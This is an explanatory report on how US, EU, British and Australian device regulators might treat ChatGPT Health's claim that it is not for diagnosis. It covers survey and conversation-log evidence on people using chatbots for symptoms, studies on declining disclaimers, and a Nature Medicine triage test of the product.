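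Under Mintz's reading, OpenAI can say ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis as long as it doesn't promote it for that use. Under the FDA's reading, the agency would weigh the disclaimer against the link to medical records, the physicians' work on training, OpenAI's knowledge of how people use the product and Simo's essay, and that evidence of a medical purpose seems stronger than the disclaimer.

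Whether to go to the hospital is the most dangerous of the three questions, but it may have a better claim to leniency than the others, because the FDA already leaves alone some software that directs people to a type of facility. OpenAI can also compare an answer telling the user to go now to a safety warning. It can't say the same of an answer that the breathlessness can wait until Thursday, which is a medical judgment that could kill the user if it is wrong. The same function produces both answers, so the FDA can't regulate the reassurance as a device while treating the warning as a precaution.

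### How the question could be formally answered

The FDA states that the Navigator's results are not a formal device determination, so using it would not settle the matter. OpenAI could ask the agency directly under section 513(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets anyone request a written statement of a device's class and the requirements that apply to it. OpenAI could also submit one function, such as explaining laboratory results, for De Novo classification, but that would mean treating the function as a device. It has little reason to do either while the FDA does not intervene.

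The FDA could put its position on record in a warning letter, and the company would normally have 15 working days to reply. But the letter would be only the agency's view, and a dispute can end, as WHOOP's did, without a ruling on whether the product was a device.

A court would have to rule if the FDA sought an injunction, a seizure or a civil penalty and OpenAI contested it. In two criminal cases about drugs, judges told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude about the seller's intention from all the relevant information. OpenAI would probably also invoke the right to free speech. The FDA maintains, and several appeals courts have agreed, that the government may use a company's speech as evidence of what a product is for. The agency added in 2021 that evidence about a product's design and a company's knowledge does not typically involve speech. That is less obvious for a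 chatbot because its output is language.

The FDA noted in the 2021 Federal Register notice that it or Congress could also adopt provisions for particular products that make a company's knowledge of how people use them sufficient evidence of intended use. Such a provision for health chatbots could make the disclaimer almost irrelevant, since OpenAI publishes figures on how many people ask ChatGPT medical questions.

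## How European, British and Australian device law treats the same claim

"Not intended for diagnosis or treatment" would probably protect OpenAI better in the European Union than in the United States, because the FDA can infer a product's purpose from its design and how people use it, while EU law relies on what the maker says about it. Britain and Australia also start from the maker's stated purpose. But the British regulator has published examples of when a symptom checker may be a device, and a typical ChatGPT answer matches several of them. No EU, British or Australian regulator appears to have ruled on ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI has not generally released in those places.

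### Where OpenAI offers the feature

OpenAI gave no reason in its January announcement for excluding the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Nine days later, *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed people in the UK and EU would not get access until the company had worked through "additional compliance measures". Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) had used the same phrase the day after the announcement. It is unclear from this phrase which law was the obstacle.

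Other reporters offered more specific explanations. Information Age, an Australian technology news site, reported that OpenAI had cited stricter privacy regulations, but that reason does not appear in OpenAI's own post. Euronews (2026) mentioned both health and data rules. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* described two possible hurdles: the EU's data-protection law, which restricts the processing of health data and its transfer to the United States, and the EU's device law. It said OpenAI was apparently trying to avoid having the product classified as a medical device.

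The list of excluded places fits privacy law slightly better than device law. Australia also requires makers to register medical devices, yet OpenAI opened the waitlist to every supported country outside the excluded area, which would include Australia. This is weak evidence, because the excluded countries have similar device laws as well as similar data-protection laws.

OpenAI has limited the feature to the United States since the July launch. It has not announced whether it admitted any Australians from the waitlist.

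Device law matters in Europe even without ChatGPT Health, because Europeans can use ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI tells users they can ask health questions without connecting anything. Someone in Lyon can, for example, type in two hemoglobin results and ask what the difference means.

### Intended purpose in EU law

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a specific medical purpose, such as the "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". OpenAI's disclaimer covers two of these seven purposes. Monitoring is the most problematic omission for OpenAI, because it promotes the product for following patterns over time. Charting a diabetic user's blood sugar might count as monitoring a disease, though charting someone's sleep does not.

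The regulation defines "intended purpose" by what the maker says in the label, the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the clinical evaluation, in which the maker assesses the evidence for its device. The definition doesn't mention the product's design or the maker's knowledge of how people use it. According to *Emerging shadow health systems*, a 2026 article on health chatbots in European law, the EU's Court of Justice has confirmed that a product falls under device law only if the manufacturer specifically intends a medical purpose. The article concludes that makers can use disclaimers and product descriptions to avoid the regulation.

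Promotional material can also count against the maker. Information Age reported that OpenAI's marketing for ChatGPT Health showed users asking how to relieve symptoms, how to examine scans and laboratory results, and what side effects certain medicines might have. If OpenAI used this material in Europe, a regulator could cite it as evidence of a medical purpose, and OpenAI would have to explain why relieving symptoms is not "alleviation of disease".

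What a product actually does may also limit the effect of a disclaimer. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) thought ChatGPT basically had no medical purpose, because OpenAI intended it to produce text. But ChatGPT's answers to a question about headaches suggested that it could also give medical advice. The firm left it to the courts to decide whether this went beyond the "scientific tenability" of the stated purpose, which roughly means that a maker can't rely on a statement that the product's performance makes untenable. This argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than it was for ChatGPT in 2023.

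### The 2025 guidance

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the EU's member states, explains the test in its non-binding *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced a revision on 17 June 2025. The revised guidance mentions AI in medical devices by name for the first time. Sobande (2025), writing for a regulatory consultancy, found that the revision made useful clarifications but no substantive changes.

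Under the guidance, a developer first checks that the product is software and that it isn't part of, or an accessory to, another device. The software must then do more with data than store it, transmit it or perform a simple search, and it must do so for the benefit of individual patients. A medical atlas fails this last condition. A general explanation of anemia probably does too, while an interpretation of one person's hemoglobin results meets it. Finally, the developer asks whether the software has a medical purpose, which again depends on the maker's intention.

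The MDCG expects the maker to describe unambiguously every function that serves a medical purpose. It also states that the risk of harm is not a criterion for whether software is a device. The Austrian law firm DORDA sees European practice moving in a different direction. Its *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* considers, among other things, how specific and personal a recommendation is and whether an error could cause real harm, and says a chatbot that performs "even partially like a medical device" should be regulated as one. This may be sensible policy, but under the MDCG guidance risk matters only after the software qualifies as a device.

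EU law also lacks the American exclusion for decision support aimed at professionals. One of the MDCG's examples of a device is software in a hospital record system that recommends therapies to clinicians and warns them about drug interactions. In the case of Fidji Simo's antibiotic, software that warned either the resident or Simo could therefore be a device, if its maker intended it for that purpose.

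### Risk classes for diagnostic software

Rule 11 of the regulation determines the risk class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least in class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. According to the MDCG, medical software generally provides such information, so few products remain in class I.

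Makers can usually certify a class I device themselves, but devices in class IIa or higher need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that checks devices before they go on sale.

If OpenAI intended ChatGPT to explain a slightly raised cholesterol result, class IIa would be plausible. If it also intended ChatGPT to tell people with chest pain whether to go to hospital, that would point to class III, because wrong advice could kill someone. When several rules apply to one device, the strictest prevails. OpenAI would therefore have good reason to seek certification for a narrow module, if it could separate one from the rest of ChatGPT.

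### Whether health chatbots for the public are devices

Some researchers think many chatbots that give medical advice to lay people are already medical devices under EU law. Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, searched app stores in November 2024 for health products built on language models. None of those they identified was approved as a medical device in the EU or the United States. Several, including "Doctor GPT" and a tool for interpreting blood tests, were in OpenAI's GPT Store, where developers offer customized versions of ChatGPT.

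Freyer and colleagues' main example is Health Tracker: BP Monitor, a phone app with an estimated five million downloads. Its "AI Doctor" feature used OpenAI's GPT-4 and introduced itself as, for instance, a cardiologist. Although the app opened with a disclaimer that it was no substitute for professional advice, they consider it a device "because of its claimed medical purpose". *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, a 2024 article on cancer treatment, similarly says that chatbots claiming to give patients medical advice are on the EU market in a way that is "likely illegal".

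The reply is that a general chatbot makes no such claim. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (2026) notes that device status depends on the manufacturer's intended medical purpose. On that test, a patient's decision to use a product medically doesn't make it a device. The article adds that one chatbot can move within minutes from explaining a pathology term to recommending an operation, and it treats this mismatch between purpose and use as a gap in the law.

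The reply is convincing for ordinary ChatGPT as a writing and research tool, but less so for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI promotes as a way for people to understand their own test results. But OpenAI doesn't present ChatGPT Health as a doctor, so the researchers' argument about apps like AI Doctor doesn't settle ChatGPT Health's status either.

The EU's AI Act also raises the question of whether ChatGPT is a medical device. According to *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, an article mainly about privacy, AI for clinical decision support counts as high-risk under the Act when it qualifies as a medical device. ChatGPT does not carry the CE mark, with which makers declare that a device meets EU requirements. If it isn't a device, it can't be classed as high-risk by this route, and even if it is, the Act's main high-risk duties for AI in regulated products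 apply only from August 2028.

### Britain's symptom-checker guidance

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces Britain's device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The agency's general position, set out in *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*, is that AI used for a medical purpose is very likely to be a device. It gives more specific advice on symptom checkers, including those with AI chatbots, in an appendix to *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*.

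Suppose someone in Leeds tells ChatGPT about three days of fever, a cough and a sharp pain when breathing in. ChatGPT answers that pneumonia is most likely and that a blood clot in the lung is less likely but serious. It advises the person to take paracetamol and see a GP (family doctor) today. The table compares this invented answer with the MHRA's examples.

| Part of the answer | Closest MHRA example | Likely status |
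|---|---|---|
| Explains what pneumonia is | Only reference information about a condition | Unlikely to be a device |
| Names two conditions out of many that fit | A subset of the conditions that match the symptoms | May be a device |
| Calls pneumonia the most likely | The likelihood of a match | May be a device |
| Recommends paracetamol | Treatment recommendations for listed conditions | May be a device |
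| Says to see a GP today | Only directing the user to suitable care | Unlikely to be a device, if it is the whole answer |

To avoid being classed as a device under these examples, ChatGPT could list every matching condition in alphabetical order, which the MHRA thinks is unlikely to make software a device, or it could tell the user only where to seek care. An alphabetical list wouldn't be very useful, though, because it would give a rare cancer the same prominence as a cold.

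That second option has the same weakness as the FDA's leniency toward software that directs people to a facility, because wrong advice on where to go can be the most dangerous part of an answer. The MHRA's examples depend more on how closely an answer resembles a diagnosis than on how dangerous a mistake would be. Intention also still matters, because British law defines a device by its maker's purpose. OpenAI could argue that the appendix covers products made to match symptoms with conditions, and that ChatGPT can do this but wasn't made for it.

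If a symptom checker is a device, the MHRA puts it in class I, or in class IIa if it "allows direct diagnosis". Software for lay users may meet that test even if it gives only an "indicative diagnosis". Telling the person in Leeds that pneumonia is the most likely cause looks very much like an indicative diagnosis.

### Blood tests and disclaimers at the MHRA's workshop

In February 2026, a workshop discussed a case close to ChatGPT Health. It was part of the AI Airlock, a program in which the MHRA and companies test how device rules apply to AI. Numan, a British digital health company, treats its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness product and wanted to know whether explaining customers' own blood results would make it a device. According to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, delegates considered the use of personal patient data a key factor. They thought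 Nu might approach the boundary for a device when it began to interpret such data to diagnose, manage or treat a condition, or was claimed to do so.

The delegates didn't think a simple disclaimer was enough for a model that tells users definitively that they have a disease. They wanted the product's actual function and risks to determine whether it is a device. But they didn't think the statement "You may have this disease" indicated a device. That is hard to reconcile with the symptom-checker guidance, where stating a likelihood points toward a device. It would also let makers easily avoid device regulation, since a chatbot can add "may" to almost any diagnosis. The delegates found existing rules unclear on whether telling users they are anemic, rather than that they have low iron, is a direct diagnosis.

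The delegates also discussed the risk that, when a regulated product stays within its approved purpose, its users will turn to a general chatbot that has no such limits. They therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. Some delegates came from companies that would benefit from this, but the risk is real. For products near the boundary, they suggested that the maker publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why its product isn't a device and how it prevents the product from becoming one, neither of which OpenAI's one-sentence disclaimer explains.

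The workshop report is not MHRA policy, but in June the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) listed updated guidance on intended purpose among the Airlock's key recommendations. The MHRA has also clarified that AI tools intended solely to transcribe or summarize clinical conversations are not devices under current rules, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. This gives OpenAI a useful comparison for summaries that patients take to appointments, but not for explanations of what is wrong with a patient.

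An independent commission set up by the MHRA published broader proposals on 10 September 2026. HTN reports that the commission wants the definition of a medical device updated to make clearer when it covers AI products, and is concerned that manufacturers now place many AI products in class I themselves. The commission also proposes staged authorization, in which new models would start under close supervision, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The government has not yet published its formal response. The MHRA currently advises the public that chatbots should not replace advice from health professionals, according to Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media*.

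### Australia

After the January announcement, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) told Information Age that it "routinely monitors the market" for new products that may meet the definition of a medical device, and that it may ask their owners for more information about particular functions. The TGA did not comment on whether ChatGPT Health is a device, and its statement doesn't show that it had opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

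The TGA is clearer about chatbots in general. Its examples of AI medical devices include chatbots that suggest, deliver or monitor treatment, whether for consumers or professionals. Companies must enter such products in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before supplying them, unless an exclusion or exemption applies. *Healthcare software*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, explains that intended purpose still matters and that general health and wellness apps will likely be excluded. A ChatGPT answer about sleep would fit that exclusion much better than one about which medicine to take.

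The exclusion may become narrower. MinterEllison, another law firm, says in its summary, *TGA publishes consultation findings*, that the TGA found some wellness apps may be devices and recommended monitoring them. The TGA also recommended an urgent review of digital mental health tools, because it no longer considered their exclusion appropriate. Supplying an unregistered device can lead to criminal or civil penalties.

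The state agency Safer Care Victoria warned hospitals in *Health service use of unregulated Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) that no generative AI program like ChatGPT was on the national register. It required health services to bring any clinical use into line with national regulation, but did not cover people using ChatGPT at home. *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (Harradine, July 2026) describes the TGA's continuing AI work and its review of software compliance, including guidance on when a doctor's AI note-taker becomes a medical device.

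## What people use ChatGPT for when they feel ill

About a quarter of American adults say they have used an AI chatbot to work out what is causing their symptoms. This matters legally because the FDA may treat how people use a product as evidence of its intended use. People debating ChatGPT often cite much larger numbers that don't measure attempts at self-diagnosis. Someone with a rash on one side of the chest might ask ChatGPT how long shingles lasts, describe the rash, ask whether it is shingles, or cancel an appointment after reading that it probably isn't. All of these are health use, but only asking whether the rash is shingles seeks a diagnosis, and only canceling the appointment replaces a doctor.

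### OpenAI's counts

In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT "health and wellness related questions" every week, and in July it put the number at more than 300 million. Both figures cover all of ChatGPT, not just the feature that connects to medical records, and may well include people who want a low-salt recipe as well as people with chest pain. They don't show how many of these people were ill, asked for a diagnosis or acted on the answer.

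The growth is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) still gave 230 million on 18 June, five weeks before the company announced 300 million. OpenAI was probably repeating an old number in June, although a 30% rise in five weeks is possible. The company didn't explain the increase in its July announcement.

According to OpenAI's January report on health use, more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health care each day. If about 230 million ask each week, the average user in that group asks on one or two days a week. The report says Americans use AI "when they first feel unwell". It gives a weekly count of messages about health insurance, 1.6 million to 1.9 million, but no count of messages about symptoms.

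In an OpenAI survey, 55% of American adults who had used AI for their health in the past three months had checked or explored symptoms with it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. OpenAI also reported that three in five adults had used AI for health in that period. This is nearly twice the share in the best independent surveys, possibly because OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users, as Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported.

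OpenAI has described the use of ChatGPT for checking symptoms inconsistently. Its April policy paper said that three in five adults had used AI to "understand symptoms, prepare for a visit, and better comprehend clinical instructions", which makes checking symptoms sound more common than the survey found. The July announcement lists typical health questions about laboratory results, appointments, doctors' explanations and healthier routines. It leaves out symptoms, although more than half of the health users in OpenAI's survey had asked about them.

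### How many people ask about symptoms

Three large surveys of American adults give better evidence. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the Pew Research Center's results. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, asked about use over the past year. Gallup and the nonprofit West Health ran the third survey, and *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (West Health, 2026) reports its results for people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days.

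| Survey | Sample | Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kikuchi and colleagues | 3,488 adults, June 2026 | To figure out what is causing symptoms | 25% of adults |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | Same | To help decide whether to go to a doctor | 15% of adults |
| KFF | 1,343 adults, February–March 2026 | To look up symptoms or general information about conditions | 27% of adults |
| KFF | Same | To help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care | 16% of adults |
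| West Health | 5,660 adults, October–December 2025 | To ask about physical symptoms | 58% of recent health users |

Pew's question comes closest to asking about diagnosis. In *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), Pew Research Center asked chatbot users whether they "ever" use chatbots for each of eight health reasons, including "To figure out what's causing symptoms". Half said yes to that reason. They make up 25% of all adults, the figure in the table, and about three-quarters of people who use chatbots for health.

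KFF's 27% is a weaker measure of self-diagnosis because it includes anyone who looked up general information, such as a person reading about a friend's diabetes. Gallup's figure covers symptoms but doesn't show whether people asked for the cause or for something else, such as how to sleep with a blocked nose.

These surveys asked about AI in general, but most of the AI users in them probably use ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI* cites the firm's January survey, in which 84% of consumers who used AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Google's Gemini.

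Many Americans have asked a chatbot what is wrong with them, but far fewer do so regularly. Pew's figure for people who have "ever" done this includes those who tried it once. In May, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults how often they use AI for health information, and 29% said at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In an earlier Pew survey, from October 2025, only 7% said they used chatbots for health information often or extremely often, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*.

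Some polls produce much higher numbers. Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans use AI tools for medical information* (2026) reports a Harris online poll in which 62% of adults (1,285 of 2,057) used AI for medical information. KFF found 32% in almost the same week. The two polls used different questions, and Harris surveyed people only online, while KFF also reached some by phone. People who answer online polls may be more likely than others to use chatbots.

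### Skipping the doctor

In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 14% of recent health users said yes when asked whether information or advice from AI had kept them from seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen" in the past 30 days. West Health also reports that 84% of recent users still saw a provider. Both can be true, since someone can skip one visit and keep another.

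In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese project from this that about 14 million adults skipped a visit. That is hard to reconcile with Gallup's finding that 25% of adults, about 66 million people, had ever used AI for health information, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. But 2,407 people, 43% of everyone surveyed, answered the question about skipped visits. Gallup may have included people who had only read AI summaries in search results and didn't think of this as using AI for health. If so, some of them skipped a visit because of a Google summary rather than ChatGPT.

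In a KFF survey, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor. The rest did not all replace a doctor with a chatbot, because someone who asks how to stretch a stiff neck may never have planned to see one. Gallup's question handles this problem better, but it relies on people knowing why they didn't see a doctor.

Neither survey shows whether the skipped visits were needed. Skipping an appointment saves time and money when the illness is a cold, but may be fatal when it is a blood clot. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile's patient with a lingering cough could have a minor or a dangerous illness and wouldn't know which.

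Surveys support the view that some people use AI for health questions because they can't afford a doctor. Among people who had recently used AI for health questions, 32% of those in households earning less than $24,000 a year had done so because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those in households earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's survey, 18% of users said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. This fits OpenAI's argument that some people turn to ChatGPT because they can't easily see a doctor.

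### What people type

Records of conversations show what people ask without relying on their memory. Microsoft researchers classified more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's chatbot, Copilot, from January 2026 (*How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026). Nearly one in five involved a person's own symptoms, test results or conditions, or those of someone they cared for. The largest category, at about 40%, was general information. EMARKETER's *Microsoft launches AI-powered Copilot Health for patient data and insights* divides the one in five into symptom questions (11% of all conversations) and questions about conditions and care (8%).

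Of the 11%, about a third concerned new or unexpected symptoms, 15% recurring or long-term symptoms, and 13% laboratory or imaging results. The two symptom shares together suggest that about 5% of Copilot's health conversations were clearly about someone's symptoms. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers list only the five largest topics in each category. They also point out that people may phrase a personal worry as a general question. For example, "What causes night sweats?" could come from a student or from someone who has them.

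This is much lower than the survey figures because surveys count people and these records count conversations. Someone who has 19 conversations about meals and one about a lump counts toward Pew's 25%, but only 5% of their conversations are about a symptom. If 11% of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users asked about symptoms, that would still be 33 million people a week. This estimate is rough because Copilot's users may differ from ChatGPT's and the 11% is a share of conversations, not people.

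Microsoft's data are also more informative about timing than OpenAI's figure of seven in ten conversations outside clinic hours, because they show how the mix of questions changes during the day. On Copilot, questions about symptoms and emotional health made up a larger share of health conversations in the evening and at night than in the morning. This pattern is consistent with people asking because clinics are closed, but also with the simpler explanation that they have more time to worry about their health after work.

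The best data on ChatGPT itself come from outside the United States. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete chat histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Depending on the country, 5% to 12% of conversations concerned health. Using Microsoft's categories, they classified 15% to 18% of the health conversations as questions about symptoms and test results, a little over 1% of all conversations. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and people with embarrassing symptoms may have been less willing to share their chats.

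None of these categories separates describing a symptom from asking what causes it. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) makes that distinction in 11,000 older conversations with various chatbots. When a user listed dizziness and a runny nose and then asked what was wrong, the study coded the symptoms and the question separately. Requests for information were most often about treatment or lifestyle, ahead of causes. The treatment questions are relevant to the disclaimer too, because OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

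In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment that gave patients a chatbot around the time of their clinic visits, two-thirds of the messages (795 of 1,192) were about symptoms. One patient described repeated tightness in the chest. Most conversations were a single question and answer, so the chatbot had little chance to ask about anything the patient had left out. People with a reason to see a doctor naturally ask about symptoms more than the general public does, so a low share of symptom questions across all conversations is weak evidence of how people use a chatbot when they feel ill.

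### Users and commentators

In Pew's survey, 47% of chatbot health users called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% somewhat helpful. Gallup found that 46% of recent users felt more confident talking to a provider, and 22% said AI had helped them identify a problem earlier. But 11% said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. These answers are better evidence of how people feel about chatbots than of whether the advice was right, because a person reassured by a wrong answer may also call it helpful.

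OpenAI's examples include Rich Kaplan, who has a rare clotting disease. When his insurer refused to pay for a therapy his clinician had recommended, he used ChatGPT to compile a review of studies for his appeal, which succeeded. Later, when he was considering over-the-counter medicines, ChatGPT warned him about kidney risks and drug interactions. Blake, an early user quoted in the July announcement, had several overlapping conditions and used ChatGPT to turn scattered records into a timeline to share with a physical therapist. OpenAI chose these stories, so they don't show how often such help succeeds. Apart from the drug warning, they describe people using ChatGPT alongside professional care, as OpenAI says it intends.

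In an Associated Press story carried by PBS, a patient asks ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor. The Star's version, *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), includes another user, who turns to AI for minor complaints when short of time. The story also reports signs that some people use AI because they struggle to get professional care. Axios wrote that some patients use ChatGPT to diagnose themselves, and that it can help them decide whether to wait for an appointment or seek emergency care.

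Commentators draw different conclusions from people's use of AI for health advice. In *Report from OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Is Becoming an Important Complement*, Gizmodo asked whether a health system can be good when millions of people turn to "a hallucinating robot for help". Tim Lash, president of the West Health Policy Center, thinks the greater risk is that health systems will move too slowly to guide the use of AI. Joe Daly of Gallup stresses that many people use AI to complement their doctors. In *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, the policy group Texas 2036 is more concerned about younger adults, for whom it thinks AI is filling gaps left by the health care system. KFF's data lend that concern some support, since 21% of adults under 30 had used AI for physical health advice without following up with a doctor, about twice the share among older adults.

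### Whether users see and heed warnings

OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis in announcements, help pages and contract terms, which a worried user may never open. A warning in the answer itself would be harder to miss. Such warnings fell from 26% of answers to 1%, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), the source of the figures EMARKETER reported.

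Researchers collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms and their treatment, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. In early 2025, they asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it said that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

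The decline is clear, but the 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, gave no disclaimers. Across all the models, disclaimers appeared in 14% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 5% of answers about emergencies. The researchers used the developer interfaces of OpenAI and other companies, so the ChatGPT app may have behaved differently.

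Sharma and colleagues fear that people will mistake a confident answer for expert guidance and delay treatment. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the problem is. They deliberately left advice to consult a doctor out of their figures, so the figures don't show that chatbots became less cautious overall. For someone with chest pain, "call an ambulance" is a more useful warning than "I am not a doctor". Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of real chats is more worrying, because some answers lacked safety warnings and others didn't refer people to a professional.

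There is little experimental evidence on whether disclaimers change what people do. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study, tested how people respond to disclaimers in finance, medicine and AI-generated information. Some participants took a disclaimer on AI-generated information as a sign of honesty and trusted the system more. Others seem to have overlooked the standard warnings, much as people learn to ignore banner ads. Participants gave medical content the highest trust ratings. The study measured trust, perceived accuracy and attention to disclaimers, so it can't show whether a sick person would see a doctor because of a warning.

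For comparison, Google's AI summaries carried small print telling readers to consult a professional for medical advice or diagnosis, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the time of its April 2025 survey. Of the more than 1,600 adults surveyed, 79% said they were likely to go online with a question about symptoms or a condition. Nearly two-thirds of this group had seen AI-generated answers, and most people considered such answers reliable. The survey doesn't show how many had read the small print or what they would have thought without it.

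A general reminder that AI makes mistakes may also add little, because many users already believe it. In Gallup's survey, only 4% of people who had recently used AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy, and about a third distrusted it. Yet 14% had skipped a medical visit because of that information. Some of them may have thought an answer they only half trusted was good enough for a minor complaint, or preferred it to a bill they couldn't pay. The statement that ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis doesn't help people in either situation decide whether their symptoms can wait.

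## How reliable ChatGPT is when people use it to assess symptoms

ChatGPT's error rate in judging how urgently symptoms need care matters to regulators as well as patients, because device rules become stricter as the potential harm grows. In the best-known test, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half of the emergencies. OpenAI says its later models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time. The two figures come from different models and test cases, and only the first comes with published data.

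### The Nature Medicine test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product from 9 to 11 January, starting two days after OpenAI announced it. The team, based mainly at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, used the ordinary web interface and logged the underlying model as GPT-5-mini in "thinking" mode.

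The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs, which made 60 vignettes (short written cases). They ran each vignette in 16 variants, producing 960 responses. The variants changed whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of transport. Some included a remark meant to sway the answer, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

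Three physicians on the team independently decided the right answers, using clinical guidelines and their own judgment, and agreed closely. They chose from four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Half the vignettes had one right answer, and for the other half the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels.

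Among the vignettes with one right answer, ChatGPT Health did best on those of intermediate urgency. It was right in 93% of responses when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77% when the patient should see one within 24–48 hours. For cases that patients could monitor at home, it was right only 35% of the time. It usually erred by suggesting an unnecessary appointment, but never sent these patients to the emergency department. In emergencies, it was right 48% of the time. In the other 52% (33 of 64 responses), it told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

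All 64 of those responses concerned either an asthma attack that had continued despite four uses of an inhaler or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT often identified the warning signs but played them down, for instance because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

When patients could safely stay at home, adding test results reduced the share of responses in which ChatGPT overrated the urgency from 95% to 34%. This supports OpenAI's claim that health data make answers more useful. But for ketoacidosis, ChatGPT made no errors in 16 responses based on symptoms alone and five in 16 when it also had laboratory results, some of which it called reassuring. Across both emergencies, the difference in errors with and without test results could have been due to chance.

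Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect, though the test was too small to rule out a meaningful one. When two levels were acceptable, remarks from friends or family did affect ChatGPT's recommendation, which changed in 13% of responses with such a remark and 3% without one. The physicians still considered nearly all the changed answers acceptable.

### Inconsistent suicide-crisis alerts

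ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one vignette, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also gave normal laboratory results.

In further tests of scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses (18%), according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses about a patient who had not thought of a method, but in none of the 32 about a new parent who had thought of one. Someone who learned to expect the banner could take its absence as a sign that the situation was less serious.

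The banner is separate from ChatGPT's written advice. In the vignette about pills, ChatGPT always recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. The missing banner was therefore not a triage error in this case, but it left a person in crisis without an immediate link to help.

### Objections to the test

The journal's reviewers questioned how much could be concluded from the 52% figure. In the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, one reviewer noted that the emergencies covered only two conditions, and argued that the model was not really being tested 960 times if most variations made little difference to its answers.

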